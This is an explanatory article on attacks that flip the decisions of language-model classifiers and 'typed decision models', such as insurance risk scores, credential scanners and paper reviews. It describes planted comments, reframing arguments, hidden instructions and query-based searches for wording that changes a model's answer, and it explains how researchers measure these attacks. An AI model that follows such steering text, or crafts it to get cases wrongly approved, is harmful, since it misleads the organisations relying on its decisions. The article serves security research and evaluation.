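# Subtle attacks that flip a language model's decision: approve or reject, high or low risk

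## What does it mean to push a model across a decision boundary?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue or answer text. Most people know these models from chat services, but organisations also use them to sort cases. One model reads job applications and returns "shortlist" or "reject", and another rates insurance claims as high or low risk. Ordinary software then acts on the answer, often without anyone reviewing the case.

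The text that the model reads often comes from someone with a stake in the result, who can reword it or add to it in a way that changes the answer. A change from one decision to the other, such as from reject to approve, is a *flip*. The edit can be small and need not look suspicious. Sometimes it is enough to add a comment that interprets facts already in the file more favorably. Security researchers study such edits as attacks, though some of the people who write them presumably think they are just presenting their case well.

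### From a claim to a payment

A policyholder at an imaginary insurer claims for a water-damaged laptop and describes the accident in a few sentences. The insurer's software adds the policy details and any notes on the file, then sends everything to a model with a fixed question, "Is this claim high risk?" The model returns its probability of "yes" as a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the software refuses the claim. Otherwise, it pays.

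The claimant controls only the statement, but different wording can change the model's number, and the payment rule uses only that number. Real systems may have more checks. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the page of a conference talk, describes a support system in which a model estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Text that misleads the model in that system could trigger a refund but couldn't raise the limit.

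The *decision boundary* is the line between two of the model's answers. For the question about risk, it is at a probability of 0.5, where the answer changes from no to yes. The *threshold* is the score or probability at which the insurer's software switches from one action to another. The two coincide in this example, but they can differ. Suppose the insurer refuses only claims with a probability above 0.8. An edit that lowers a claim's probability from 0.53 to 0.49 then flips the model's answer but doesn't affect the payment. An edit that lowers it from 0.82 to 0.78 gets the claim paid, although the model still answers "high risk".

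With the threshold at 0.5 again, the insurer would refuse a claim at 0.53 and another at 0.90. If both claimants find wording that lowers the probability by 0.04, the first claim falls to 0.49 and the insurer pays it, but the second falls to 0.86 and the insurer still refuses it. The outcomes differ because the claims had different *margins*, or distances from the decision boundary, which were 0.03 for the first and 0.40 for the second. An insurer that tracked only the average change in its scores would therefore learn little about how many payments had changed. Claimants can't tell how close they were to the boundary either, because a refusal letter looks the same at 0.53 as at 0.90.

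### LLM judges and typed decision models

These attacks are older than language models. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam message to get it past another filter. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described the weakness in linear classifiers, programs that give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a cut-off. Each "good word" that a spammer inserts lowers the total, and enough of them bring it below the cut-off. Researchers call these *evasion attacks* because the attacker changes only the input, not the classifier. In 2012 and 2013, Battista Biggio and others showed that more complicated, non-linear classifiers were also vulnerable, though many researchers had hoped they would resist. Their attacks used the classifier's own gradient, the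 direction in which a change to the input moves the score fastest. From 2014, Christian Szegedy and others fooled deep neural networks for images in a similar way.

A language model can do a classifier's job without special training, because the developer can write the question in plain words. A language model asked to grade, rank or approve something is called an *LLM judge*. It usually writes its verdict as text, and software then has to extract it. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) lists several older related methods, including judges that grade against a written rubric and search tools that order results by whether a model favours the word "true" or "false" for each one.

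A *typed decision model* is a language model that returns a probability, an option or a score, and no free text. The caller sends the text of the case, which developers call the *state*, and one or more questions, each with its own list of permitted answers. The best-known such model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), advertised response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Almeida also wrote that Jev cannot hallucinate, which is true in the narrow sense that a model that writes no sentences can't invent facts in them. It can still return "approve" for a claim that should be refused.

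Other developers copied the idea within days. On 21 September, Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026) described Kev, a project that turns the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 into decision models of three sizes. Tang and Zheng found at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface in papers that appeared by 24 September. OpenAI made its own service for "questions with bounded answers" generally available on 22 October, according to its *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that the document company Box, an early user, tried the service on 30 certificates of insurance, letting it route the routine ones and sending lower-confidence cases to reviewers. Box's trial is quite similar to the example of the invented insurer above.

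How new this is remains debatable. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's launch and found no evidence that the typed output makes a model more accurate than reading the probabilities of the answer labels from a comparable ordinary model. The clear gains were in speed and cost, which matter because a company can afford to run a cheap, fast model on every claim. Willison worries that Jev returns only a number, whereas an ordinary language model can offer a justification, even if it is unreliable. If Jev returns 0.53 for the laptop claim, nobody at the insurer can ask it which sentence tipped the decision.

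### How an answer becomes a decision

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three types of question: yes or no, a choice among options, and a score on a scale. OpenAI's service offers the same three. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) recorded Jev's answers to all three types for a single support ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept failing.

For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "Noul" (from the Bernoulli distribution), the model returns the probability of yes. Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a same-day reply and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026), an attack study, counts any probability above 0.5 as yes, so the decision is yes for the reply and no for the refund. The margin is the probability's distance from 0.5.

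A choice question returns a probability for each option, and the decision is the option with the highest probability. Jev sent the ticket to the billing team with a probability of 0.97. The decision boundary is wherever the two leading options tie, so it has no fixed value, and with several options the tie can be well below 0.5. If four teams have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, moving 0.03 from the first to the second changes those two to 0.37 and 0.38, and the ticket goes to the second team.

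Large margins give some protection, but they don't make a case safe. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on typed decision models, describes a case in which Jev had to categorize a question about how many disposable virtual cards a customer could create per day. Jev correctly chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00. After the attack appended an unsound argument for another category, Jev chose that category with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97. A movement of 0.04 would not have changed the decision, but attackers aren't restricted to movements that small.

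A score question takes a little arithmetic. The developer describes a ladder of levels, here calm (0), mildly annoyed (1), frustrated (2) and angry (3), and the model spreads its probability over them. The score is the average level, with each level weighted by its probability:

score = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃

Jev's score for the ticket was 2.34. The nearest level is 2, so the decision is "frustrated". The boundary with "angry" is at 2.5, which leaves a margin of 0.16. Because the score is an average, it changes more when probability moves further along the ladder. Shifting 0.10 of probability from frustrated to angry raises the score by 0.10, while shifting the same amount from calm to angry raises it by 0.30.

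Software often skips the rounding and compares the raw score with its own threshold. Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and a language model, can screen incoming requests this way. It uses Jev to score each request from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) on three kinds of danger, and rejects the request if any score reaches 2. A top score of 1.8 would round to 2, but the gateway still lets the request through. So an attacker can sometimes succeed by getting the raw score below the software's threshold, even if the model's rounded answer stays the same.

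The software may also have more than two actions. Hu and colleagues give the example of sending cases with yes/no probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer. Under that rule, the laptop claim goes to a person both before the edit, at 0.53, and after it, at 0.49. To get paid automatically, the claimant would have to bring the probability below 0.3. Rules of this kind are called *confidence gates*, and how well they withstand attacks is a separate question.

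### Who writes the input, and what they want

In all these systems, the developer normally writes the question and outsiders supply much of the state, such as a job application, a paper or a support ticket. People with no formal part in the case can often add text too, such as a public comment or a reply in a thread. Hu and colleagues assume that the standard attacker controls part of the state, such as a note on an insurance claim. They also consider a stronger attacker who can edit text inside the question, including the descriptions of the options. This might happen when a model picks among products and each seller writes the description of its own product.

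Wang and colleagues also distinguish text by its source. A case has a record followed by entries from various people, only some of whom have the authority to supply or change facts. A designated reviewer might have that authority, but an anonymous commenter would not. The attacker in their experiments can't change the record and writes only comments, which the application labels as external. The laptop claimant doesn't fit this scheme well, because the insurer has to get the facts of the accident from the person claiming the money.

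Security researchers use the term *indirect prompt injection* for text that someone places in material a model will read, in order to steer what the model does. It is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. Somebody else feeds in the document, web page or claim form that contains the text. The classic version is an instruction hidden in the document. Published estimates of how often such instructions work on Jev range from 1.8%, in a result that Wang and colleagues cite, to 92.0%, for one method that Hu and colleagues tested. The inserted text can also be an argument or an opinion. Some attacks insert nothing and only reword or misspell the existing text.

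Attackers vary a lot in what they can see. The experiments generally assume *black-box access*, meaning the attacker can send text to the model and read its answer but can't see its internal workings. In both studies, the answer includes the exact probabilities or the score, and the attacker can try many times, up to 100 queries per case for Wang and colleagues. Their attacker also knows which decision is correct. This is probably realistic, because someone who makes a false claim about a burst pipe knows the claim is false.

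The rest of the set-up gives an attacker advantages that most claimants don't have. A real claimant typically gets one outcome per claim, without a number, and doesn't know the question the insurer asks. But Jev is a commercial product that outsiders can query too, and Willison points out that hundreds or even thousands of trial prompts cost only a few cents. The experiments therefore represent a well-prepared attacker better than an ordinary applicant who polishes a paragraph without testing it.

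Attackers also differ in what they count as success. Researchers call an attack *targeted* if the attacker needs one particular answer, as the fraudulent claimant needs the one that leads to payment. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong answer will do. Someone who wants to disrupt a company's support desk, for example, may be content to have a ticket about failed payouts sent to either the sales queue or the login queue, since both are wrong. The two kinds of attack are equivalent on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. When there are several wrong answers, getting a particular one is harder than getting any of them.

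An attacker may also succeed without causing a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues include attacks on *review load*, in which the attacker lowers the model's confidence in correct answers until the software sends the cases to people. Suppose the insurer reviews every claim scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and an attacker pushes a batch of honest claims from 0.10 to 0.35. The model still correctly answers that these claims are not high risk, but staff must now review each one, which leaves them less time for the suspicious claims.

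## How does this differ from getting a model to produce forbidden content?

The best-known attack on a language model is the *jailbreak*, in which a user tries to get text that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, describes the attacker's aim as making the model violate safety policies and produce harmful content. The claimant with the water-damaged laptop instead wants the insurer's model to answer "not high risk," an answer it gives routinely and that is right for most claims but wrong for this one.

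*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, lists "integrity violations" and "misuse violations" separately. In a presentation, Vassilev described an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which fits the laptop claim. A jailbreak would naturally go under misuse. Prompt injection appears under both headings, but *indirect* prompt injection, where the text arrives inside other material, is listed under integrity but not misuse. The classification has no misuse heading for predictive systems such as classifiers, presumably because a program that only outputs labels cannot produce forbidden text.

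### What an observer can see in the output

Someone who reads the output of a successful jailbreak can usually tell that it worked, because the output contains the forbidden content, such as instructions for making a bomb. Researchers rely on this when they count successes. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, a separate program called a safety judge reads the response and determines whether the attack achieved its goal. The study assumes that this judge is reliable, which is less likely to be true for borderline responses. But the judge needs only the attack's goal and the response to make its decision.

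Suppose instead that the insurer's log shows a probability of 0.12 for the laptop claim, followed by a payment. An honest claim could have produced the same line. To find out whether the payment was a mistake, someone has to open the file and judge the claim again, which is the work the insurer bought the model to avoid. Even a wrong answer wouldn't prove there had been an attack, because models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, Jev answered 92.9% of the questions correctly before any attack, which means it got about one in fourteen wrong.

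A chat model can refuse a request, and the refusal shows up in the logs. A typed decision model can't refuse, as Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *JevBreak*, because it has to return one of the permitted answers. One of their examples is a tool that scans public code for passwords and keys published by accident. When the tool had flagged a real credential, they added a sentence to the code excerpt that made Jev answer "placeholder or test", with a probability of 0.84 in one version and 0.80 in the next. They did the same with all seven models in the study, using a different sentence for each and only 15 to 18 queries per model. "Placeholder" is a normal answer for such a tool, so the log would show nothing unusual.

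A model that can only return "approve" or "reject" can't give anyone a bomb recipe, but an attacker can still make it return the wrong answer. Birur and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through two interfaces. For cases the model had originally got right, they picked a wrong answer in advance and counted how often they could obtain it. They succeeded in 88.2% of attempts through the Decisions API, which returns only permitted answers, and in 76.5% through an ordinary chat interface. When the chat model could reason before answering, the figure fell to 59.9%, so the attacks still worked more than half the time. The interface that rules out forbidden text was therefore the easier one to steer, though these results cover only one model.

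### Why safety benchmarks miss a wrong decision

Hu and colleagues found that none of five existing benchmarks for attacks on language models could measure whether an attack flips a model's decision. All five depend on what the model writes or does. HarmBench tests whether the model writes something harmful, and BIPIA tests whether its response obeys instructions hidden in outside material. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an *agent*, a model that can operate other software, takes an action the attacker chose. BadRobot covers harmful physical actions by robots.

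A typed decision model would get a perfect score on HarmBench whatever an attacker did to it, because none of its permitted answers is a harmful text. The tests for agents don't help much either. In the laptop example, the insurer's ordinary software makes the payment, and it uses the same command for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about scientific peer review in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. Some conferences have begun to use language models to assess papers. General safety benchmarks cover things like hate speech, but an author who cheats wants to turn a "reject" into an "accept". The models in their experiments had to justify every score in writing, but a test for hate speech would not flag a review that praises a weak paper.

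To score decisions, researchers need to know the correct answer to each case. Sahoo and colleagues included 30 conference templates among their 200 test documents. These have the formatting of a paper but no scientific content, so even a non-expert can see that accepting one is a mistake. The correct answer is harder to establish for real papers and insurance claims. People may disagree about it, and the attacker's text may even have changed it, so a changed decision isn't necessarily wrong.

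### Input that breaks no rule

A jailbreak is also often easier to recognise from the input. The user may disguise the request for forbidden content, but it is still there, and the operator can look for it.

The text in a decision attack may contain nothing anyone would want to forbid. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Jev correctly rated a sarcastic review as negative, then changed its rating to neutral after two outside comments describing a sarcastic phrase in it as praise were added. People often misread sarcasm, and few websites would delete a comment for it. A note that gives a charitable interpretation of an insurance claim is just as ordinary, as is an abstract its author has reworded to sound more important.

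Wang and colleagues argue that no content filter can tell such a comment apart from a harmless opinion, since it contains no false statements or commands. Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their tests, flawed arguments for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions. Without the 17 texts that matched a filter for command words, the figure was 77.6%, so the attack didn't depend on hidden commands. A keyword filter is crude, and a better one might recognise bad arguments, but it would also have to let good ones through.

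Testing only with explicit commands can therefore make a vulnerable model seem fairly safe. Birur and colleagues compared several fixed one-sentence additions and found that a claim that somebody had already made the decision worked up to 57 times as often as an explicit command.

Some decision attacks look less innocent. The attacker hides text in a document or claims an authority they don't have, and a person who noticed either would know something was wrong. But these decisions are automated so that a person doesn't have to read every file.

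### Evasion or prompt injection?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, classifies attacks by what the attacker puts into the model. Its *Input threats* defines *evasion* as supplying data crafted to mislead a model into doing its task incorrectly. Examples include the old attacks on spam filters and a slightly altered traffic sign that a self-driving car misreads. *Prompt injection* means supplying manipulative instructions. It is direct if the user gives the instructions and indirect if a third party does. OWASP uses "jailbreak" for prompt injection aimed at a model's safety training.

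Decision attacks can be either prompt injection or evasion. In one of OWASP's examples of indirect prompt injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in the application telling the model to invite them to an interview. If the applicant instead listed skills they didn't have and gave no instruction, that would be evasion, even though the goal is the same. The comments on the sarcastic review are also evasion. The attack by Birur and colleagues fits both categories because its added text combines several components, including one that asserts an answer, which is data, and another that tells the model what to output, which is an instruction. The two kinds of attack also overlap when the decision is itself a content check, such as whether a forum post is offensive.

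The line between data and instructions is blurry partly because a language model receives both in the same prompt. OWASP contrasts this with databases, where developers can strictly separate commands from the data they act on. Definitions of prompt injection also vary in breadth. OWASP's August 2026 list of the top ten risks, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, defines it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under that definition, a persuasive comment also counts.

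The distinction matters because developers look up countermeasures by category. Much of OWASP's advice on prompt injection is about finding instructions in the input, which does little against a comment that contains none. Its advice on evasion fits better, and includes limiting how often someone can query the model and hiding the exact probabilities. Both make it harder to find wording that works. OWASP also warns that looking for unusual input is often ineffective against evasion, because attackers design the input to look normal.

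### Who gains and who is harmed

OWASP notes that a direct prompt injection doesn't normally affect anyone else, because the person who writes the prompt also receives the output. This is true of the system's other users, but someone who obtains bomb instructions may go on to hurt people. That harm depends on what the person does next, whereas in a decision attack the damage can follow as soon as the software acts on the answer. Birur and colleagues list possible harms in different fields: a restrictive clause in a contract never reaches a lawyer, a critical software vulnerability is classed as routine, or a customer's complaint stalls in a queue. If a company shortlists only ten applicants, a false "shortlist" for one person also excludes someone else, who will probably never find out why.

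The people with a motive to attack also differ. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates users who send prompts to a model from outsiders who control documents, emails or support tickets that it may read later. The first group includes jailbreakers, who seek forbidden content. In decision systems, many of the outsiders have a motive simply because they want their claim paid or their job application accepted, so the possible attackers include many people who would never think of jailbreaking a chatbot.

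It is unclear how many people with a motive to flip a model's decision actually try. Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents of prompt injection, although OWASP ranks it as the biggest risk. The low count is weak evidence that decision attacks are rare, because a wrong approval is easy to overlook.

### Where honest self-presentation ends

Most of these people are also entitled to make their case. Insurers ask claimants for statements, and employers don't expect job applicants to write neutrally.

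Wang and colleagues judge a change of decision by where the text behind it comes from. They consider the change legitimate only if it results from a change to the facts by someone with the authority to make it. They count any other change as manipulation, even if the comment behind it is true and the writer sincere. This view rests partly on a principle of rational choice, that a decision shouldn't depend on how someone describes the same problem. It also draws on the game theory concept of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that someone can send without effort or penalty and that the receiver can't check. A rational receiver ignores such messages if the sender wants sufficiently different things. "This was obviously an accident" is cheap talk from a claimant, whereas the insurer can verify a plumber's invoice for the burst pipe.

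This line has a big practical advantage for system designers, because software can record who wrote a comment but can't detect whether the writer was honest.

If the model has misread a claim and someone unauthorised points this out, a corrected decision would still count as manipulation. That seems much too strict as a standard for how people should behave. Wang and colleagues would have an authorised reviewer make the correction instead, which is reasonable if the organisation has such a reviewer and the reviewer reads the comments. Their four techniques also come from the theory of argumentation: reinterpreting a fact, adding a step of reasoning, reframing the standard, and making the case for a different answer. Lawyers use all of these, and so does anyone who writes a good letter of appeal.

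The clarity of the question also matters. Wang and colleagues think these comments work because a question rarely settles how its criterion applies to every case. "High risk" could mean that a claim is probably fraudulent or just that it is expensive, and a claimant who argues for one meaning is specifying something the insurer left open. Reframing the criterion was the most effective of the four techniques in their experiments. Wang and colleagues accept that some readers may see reframing as changing the question rather than arguing about the answer, but the attack still worked without it.

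A more permissive view would allow any persuasion that is honest and open, meaning that the facts are true, the writer hides nothing, and a careful human reader would give the argument about as much weight as the model does. A well-written statement passes this test, but a hidden instruction fails it. The awkward case is a comment that reads like a sincere opinion but was chosen because it was the one attempt in a hundred that flipped the model. This writer knows the right answer and is arguing for a wrong one, which is dishonest even if every sentence is defensible. Another claimant might write the same words by chance and believe them. That claimant would have done nothing wrong, but the insurer would still have paid a claim it should have refused.

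Reviewers are sometimes at fault too. Sahoo and colleagues describe reviewers who use language models to summarise and score papers, although major conferences prohibit it. They cite an estimate that AI generated up to 21% of the reviews at leading conferences such as ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An author who plants text for such a model might feel that the reviewer cheated first. That is a fair complaint about the reviewer, but it doesn't make a weak paper better or help the authors who planted no text.

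## When is a changed decision a wrong decision?

Suppose the insurer's model rates the laptop claim as high risk, and the claimant then sends in a plumber's invoice for the burst pipe. The model now answers "not high risk". The claimant has an interest in the outcome, but the new answer is probably right. A study that counted every changed decision as a successful attack would include this one, although the model had only taken relevant evidence into account.

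Earlier research on text classifiers had the same problem. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One attack changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and the classifier called the review negative, as most people would. Human judges rated from 1 to 5 how well such edits kept the meaning. Two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had set. When they tightened the rules of one attack to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

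*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a valid attack as one after which the text still belongs in its original category. This is a better requirement than keeping the meaning, because an edit can keep the meaning and still change the category. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", for example, keeps a sentence's meaning but matters if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. For decision models, the equivalent is an *answer-preserving edit*, a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same.

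### Facts, rules and correct answers

It is often hard to judge whether a new decision is right on its merits. Wang and colleagues try to avoid having to do so. They treat the correct decision as the result of applying a rule to facts:

D* = R(F)

F stands for the facts of the case, which come from the record and from anyone with the authority to update it. R is the rule, which consists of the question, its permitted answers and its criterion, such as what counts as high risk. D* is the correct decision. A fact is new if it concerns this particular case and the record neither states nor strictly implies it. For example, a comment that the same pipe burst last year adds a new fact, but a comment that water damages laptops is only general knowledge.

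With R fixed, D* can change only if F does. Wang and colleagues therefore accept only an authorised change of facts as a legitimate reason for a new decision and call everything else manipulation.

A manipulation in this sense can also correct a mistake, so the definition alone doesn't show that a manipulated decision is wrong. Wang and colleagues need *invariance* to show that. This is the principle, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that a decision shouldn't depend on how someone describes the problem. For example, a patient who would accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it should also accept it when told that 10% die.

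Suppose the model decides a case correctly from the record, and outsiders then add comments that contain no new facts. F and R are unchanged, so D* is too. Since the model's first decision matched D*, we know that any different decision must be wrong without having to examine it.

Invariance is a standard for how a decision maker should behave, and real people often violate it. A comment can help a reader who has overlooked something in the record, but the argument covers only cases that the model had already got right, where it needed no help.

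It is harder to assume that the rule and the facts together determine a single answer, because they may not if the question is vague. "Correct" also means correct given the file. If a job applicant invents a qualification, a model that shortlists the applicant has still read the application correctly. This is *data injection*, text that gives no instructions but adds content that may be false. Comparing the model's answers with and without the added text can't reveal the lie, so somebody has to check the qualification.

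### New facts don't always change the answer

*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, which allows the attack to add new facts as long as the correct answer stays the same. The attack adds a few sentences of natural-sounding background to push a model towards one particular wrong answer. In one example, a question about climate ethics, Jev chose the correct definition of a term with a probability of 0.97. After the attack added a sentence about consequences for later generations, Jev chose a wrong definition with a probability of 0.54. The added sentence was relevant to the topic but did not change what the term meant.

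Wang and colleagues ran this attack on their own test cases, using the published code, and obtained 125 successes. They then gave the record, the question and the added text to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model not used in the attack. It found new facts in 99 of the 125 and rejected two more for other reasons, so 24 passed. On MuSR, a set of long stories with questions about them, the number of successes fell from 40 to 2.

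The same check passed 65 of the 75 successes of Wang and colleagues' own attack. On roughly the same number of cases, the attack by Xu and colleagues looks stronger before the check, with 125 successes to 75, but weaker after it, with 24 to 65. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues' attack filters out new facts as it runs, while the attack by Xu and colleagues wasn't designed to avoid them.

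Wang and colleagues also ran a blinded human audit. Two graduate students who were not authors of the study both examined 30 random successes from each of three attacks. Both students found a new fact in 17 of the 30 texts from the attack by Xu and colleagues. There was no text in which both found one from the attack by Wang and colleagues, or from a simple attack by Hu and colleagues that appends an observer's opinion. If one student's objection is enough to disqualify a text, 4 of the 30 successes were valid for Xu's attack, 27 for Wang's and all 30 for Hu's.

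The audit suggests that the automatic check was fairly strict, but not absurdly so. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 81% of the successes from the attack by Xu and colleagues. The two students rejected 57% of their sample when both had to object, and 87% when one objection was enough.

However, Xu and colleagues got a very different result from their own audit. Three annotators judged 250 additions that had flipped the model's decision, mixed with 100 that had not. By majority vote, 229 of the 250 successful additions (91.6%) were natural, kept the correct answer and contained no decisive evidence against it. The figure for the failed additions was 93%. The similar figures are useful evidence that the attack did not work by changing the correct answer, since that should have produced more invalid texts among the successes than among the failures.

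These audits are compatible because they checked for different things. A text can contain a new fact without changing the correct answer, as with the sentence about later generations. So the flip might have been legitimate in any of the 99 cases, but nobody has established in how many it was.

Wang and colleagues asked the two students whether each added text would change the correct decision, and the students barely agreed. Their kappa was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14, whereas on new facts it was 0.78. The annotators for Xu and colleagues reached 0.79 on whether the original answer still held. It isn't clear why they agreed so much more, but part of the reason may be that many of their cases were knowledge questions, whose answers rarely depend on the surrounding story.

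Banning new facts is easier to enforce, but it excludes some cases where the model made an error. Allowing new facts that don't change the correct answer is closer to what a researcher wants to know, but people don't always judge consistently which facts those are.

### Reviewing the edits

A test also has to start from decisions that the model got right, or the model's ordinary mistakes will look like successful attacks. Hu and colleagues send each question to Jev twice before they search for an attack. If either answer is wrong, they leave the question out of the success rate.

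Hu and colleagues then review the edits, because the language model that writes them sometimes changes the correct answer by accident. First, a DeepSeek model votes three times on whether the reference answer still holds. This pass is lenient, so every edit that fooled any of the tested models gets a stricter review. The stricter criteria tend to reject too many edits, so at this stage they remove an edit only if OpenAI's GPT-6.1 agrees that the answer has changed. The review and a mechanical rule for duplicate options cut the number of edits from 7,802 to 5,586.

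The review made the most difference to an attack that adds near-miss options, meaning wrong answers that differ from a correct one in a single detail. Before the review, this attack succeeded 38.4% of the time on Jev. But many of the "wrong" options were the correct answer in other words, so a model that chose one hadn't made a mistake. Only 67 of the 357 edits passed the review, and the success rate fell to 8.3%. The rate for direct commands to return a wrong answer hardly changed, from 93.1% to 92.0%.

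*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu et al., 2026) uses a simpler check. Two outside models answer the edited question without seeing the reference answer, and an attack counts as a success only if both still give the reference answer. Under this rule, the share of Jev's correct decisions that at least one attack flipped fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. On a task built around negation, where the model chooses the relevant passage, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

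The check can also change which attack appears more serious. In a robot-arm task, one word-substitution attack flipped 80.8% of Jev's correct decisions, and an attack based on misspellings flipped 48.7%. After the check, the figures fell to 3.8% and 33.3%.

This kind of check can also be too strict. An edit that fools both Jev and one of the outside models fails the check, even if a person would see immediately that the correct answer hadn't changed. The 36.6% may therefore miss some real errors. Lan and colleagues had people make the final decision for the smaller collection of 141 text edits on which they compared 30 models.

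The two benchmarks also treat rejected edits differently. Hu and colleagues exclude them when calculating the success rate, while Lan and colleagues count them as failed attacks. Hu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 46.3% for Jev, which would be 32.3% if they counted rejected edits as failures.

### Noise and near ties

A model can give different answers to the same input, so some decisions would change without any attack. The *noise floor* is how often a decision changes when the same input is sent again. Hu and colleagues found that 4 of 2,388 calls with unchanged questions (0.17%) gave a wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated each query once, 1.4% of the decisions flipped. The rate was also 1.4% when they appended a neutral note, which suggests that extra text has little effect by itself.

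Lan and colleagues reran each unchanged request eight times and counted the case if any of the eight answers was wrong. Depending on the task, this happened in between 0% and 10% of cases. Part of the difference from the other studies is just the number of tries. With an error rate of 0.17% per call, the chance of at least one error in eight independent calls is

1 − (1 − 0.0017)⁸

or a little over 1%. The calls probably aren't independent, because errors should cluster in the cases closest to the boundary, but the general point holds. If an attack gets many attempts at each case, its success rate needs a noise floor that allows for many attempts as well.

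A search that tries dozens of texts and keeps the best one will sometimes pick a text that flipped the decision only by chance. Sending the final text again guards against this. Wang and colleagues did so five times for each of their 75 successes on Jev, and 72 of them flipped the decision every time. Hu and colleagues make three new calls and require at least two wrong answers to count a success.

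When a case is near the boundary, almost any edit could flip the decision, even if the model is perfectly repeatable. Wang and colleagues therefore mainly count *margin flips*, which end at least a tenth of the scale beyond the boundary. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of yes has to fall to 0.4 or lower. In a choice question, a wrong option has to lead the best correct one by at least 0.1. On a five-level score from 0 to 4, the score has to end up at least 0.4 outside the correct range. For the sarcastic review that Jev came to rate as neutral, the score had to reach 1.9, and the two comments raised it from 0.50 to 2.01.

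This requirement reduced the number of flips from 97 to 75 out of 216. Most of the difference came from review ratings like this one, where the number fell from 25 to 11. The stricter count is better evidence that the attack has an effect. It isn't a better measure of harm, because an insurer with a threshold of 0.5 pays a claim scored at 0.49 just as it pays one scored at 0.10.

### Working out the attack success rate

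Hu and colleagues build most of these safeguards into their formula. A case is *eligible* if the model passed both calls before the search, answered at least two of three later calls with the original text correctly, and the edit passed the review. The attack succeeds if at least two of three calls with the edited text give a wrong answer:

attack success rate = (1/|E|) · Σ 1[wᵢ ≥ 2]

Here E is the set of eligible cases, |E| is their number, and wᵢ is the number of wrong answers in the three attacked calls for case i. The bracketed term is 1 if at least two answers were wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the successes.

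In an invented example, ten insurance claims are all high risk, and an attacker wants the model to answer "not high risk". Claims 1 to 8 passed both calls before the search, and claims 9 and 10 did not.

| Claim | Correct answers, original text (of 3) | Correct answer unchanged by the edit? | Wrong answers, edited text (of 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | yes | 3 | success |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 2 | success |
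| 3 | 3 | yes | 1 | failure |
| 4 | 3 | yes | 0 | failure |
| 5 | 3 | yes | 0 | failure |
| 6 | 2 | yes | 3 | success |
| 7 | 3 | yes | 0 | failure |
| 8 | 3 | no | 3 | not eligible |
| 9 | 0 | yes | 3 | not eligible |
| 10 | 1 | yes | 2 | not eligible |

The attack succeeds on three of the seven eligible claims, a success rate of 42.9%. Claim 3 counts as a failed attack because one wrong answer in three could be chance. In claim 8, the edit added a genuine invoice that made the claim low risk, so the model's answers are wrong only according to an outdated answer key.

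Without the safeguards, the reported success rate would be 60%, because most of the model's answers were wrong on six of the ten claims. Keeping claim 8 and counting it as a failed attack would give 3/8, or 37.5%. The model gave one wrong answer in the 24 calls with the original text of claims 1 to 8, a noise floor of 4.2% per call. The attack's success rate is well above that, but with only seven eligible claims, one more success would raise it by 14 percentage points.

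### Can models check models?

The formula's results are only as reliable as the reference answers. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, 586 of the 862 reference answers came from Jev itself, on questions where its answers were stable over ten runs. People reviewed or settled 185 of the others.

To test the answer key, Hu and colleagues had three language-model agents answer every question without seeing Jev's answers. The agents agreed with 584 of the 591 labels that originally came from Jev, and five of the seven disputed labels were wrong. This is good evidence against careless slips in the key, but weaker evidence against mistakes that language models share. If Jev and the agents all misread a question in the same way, an attack that moved Jev to the right answer would count as a success.

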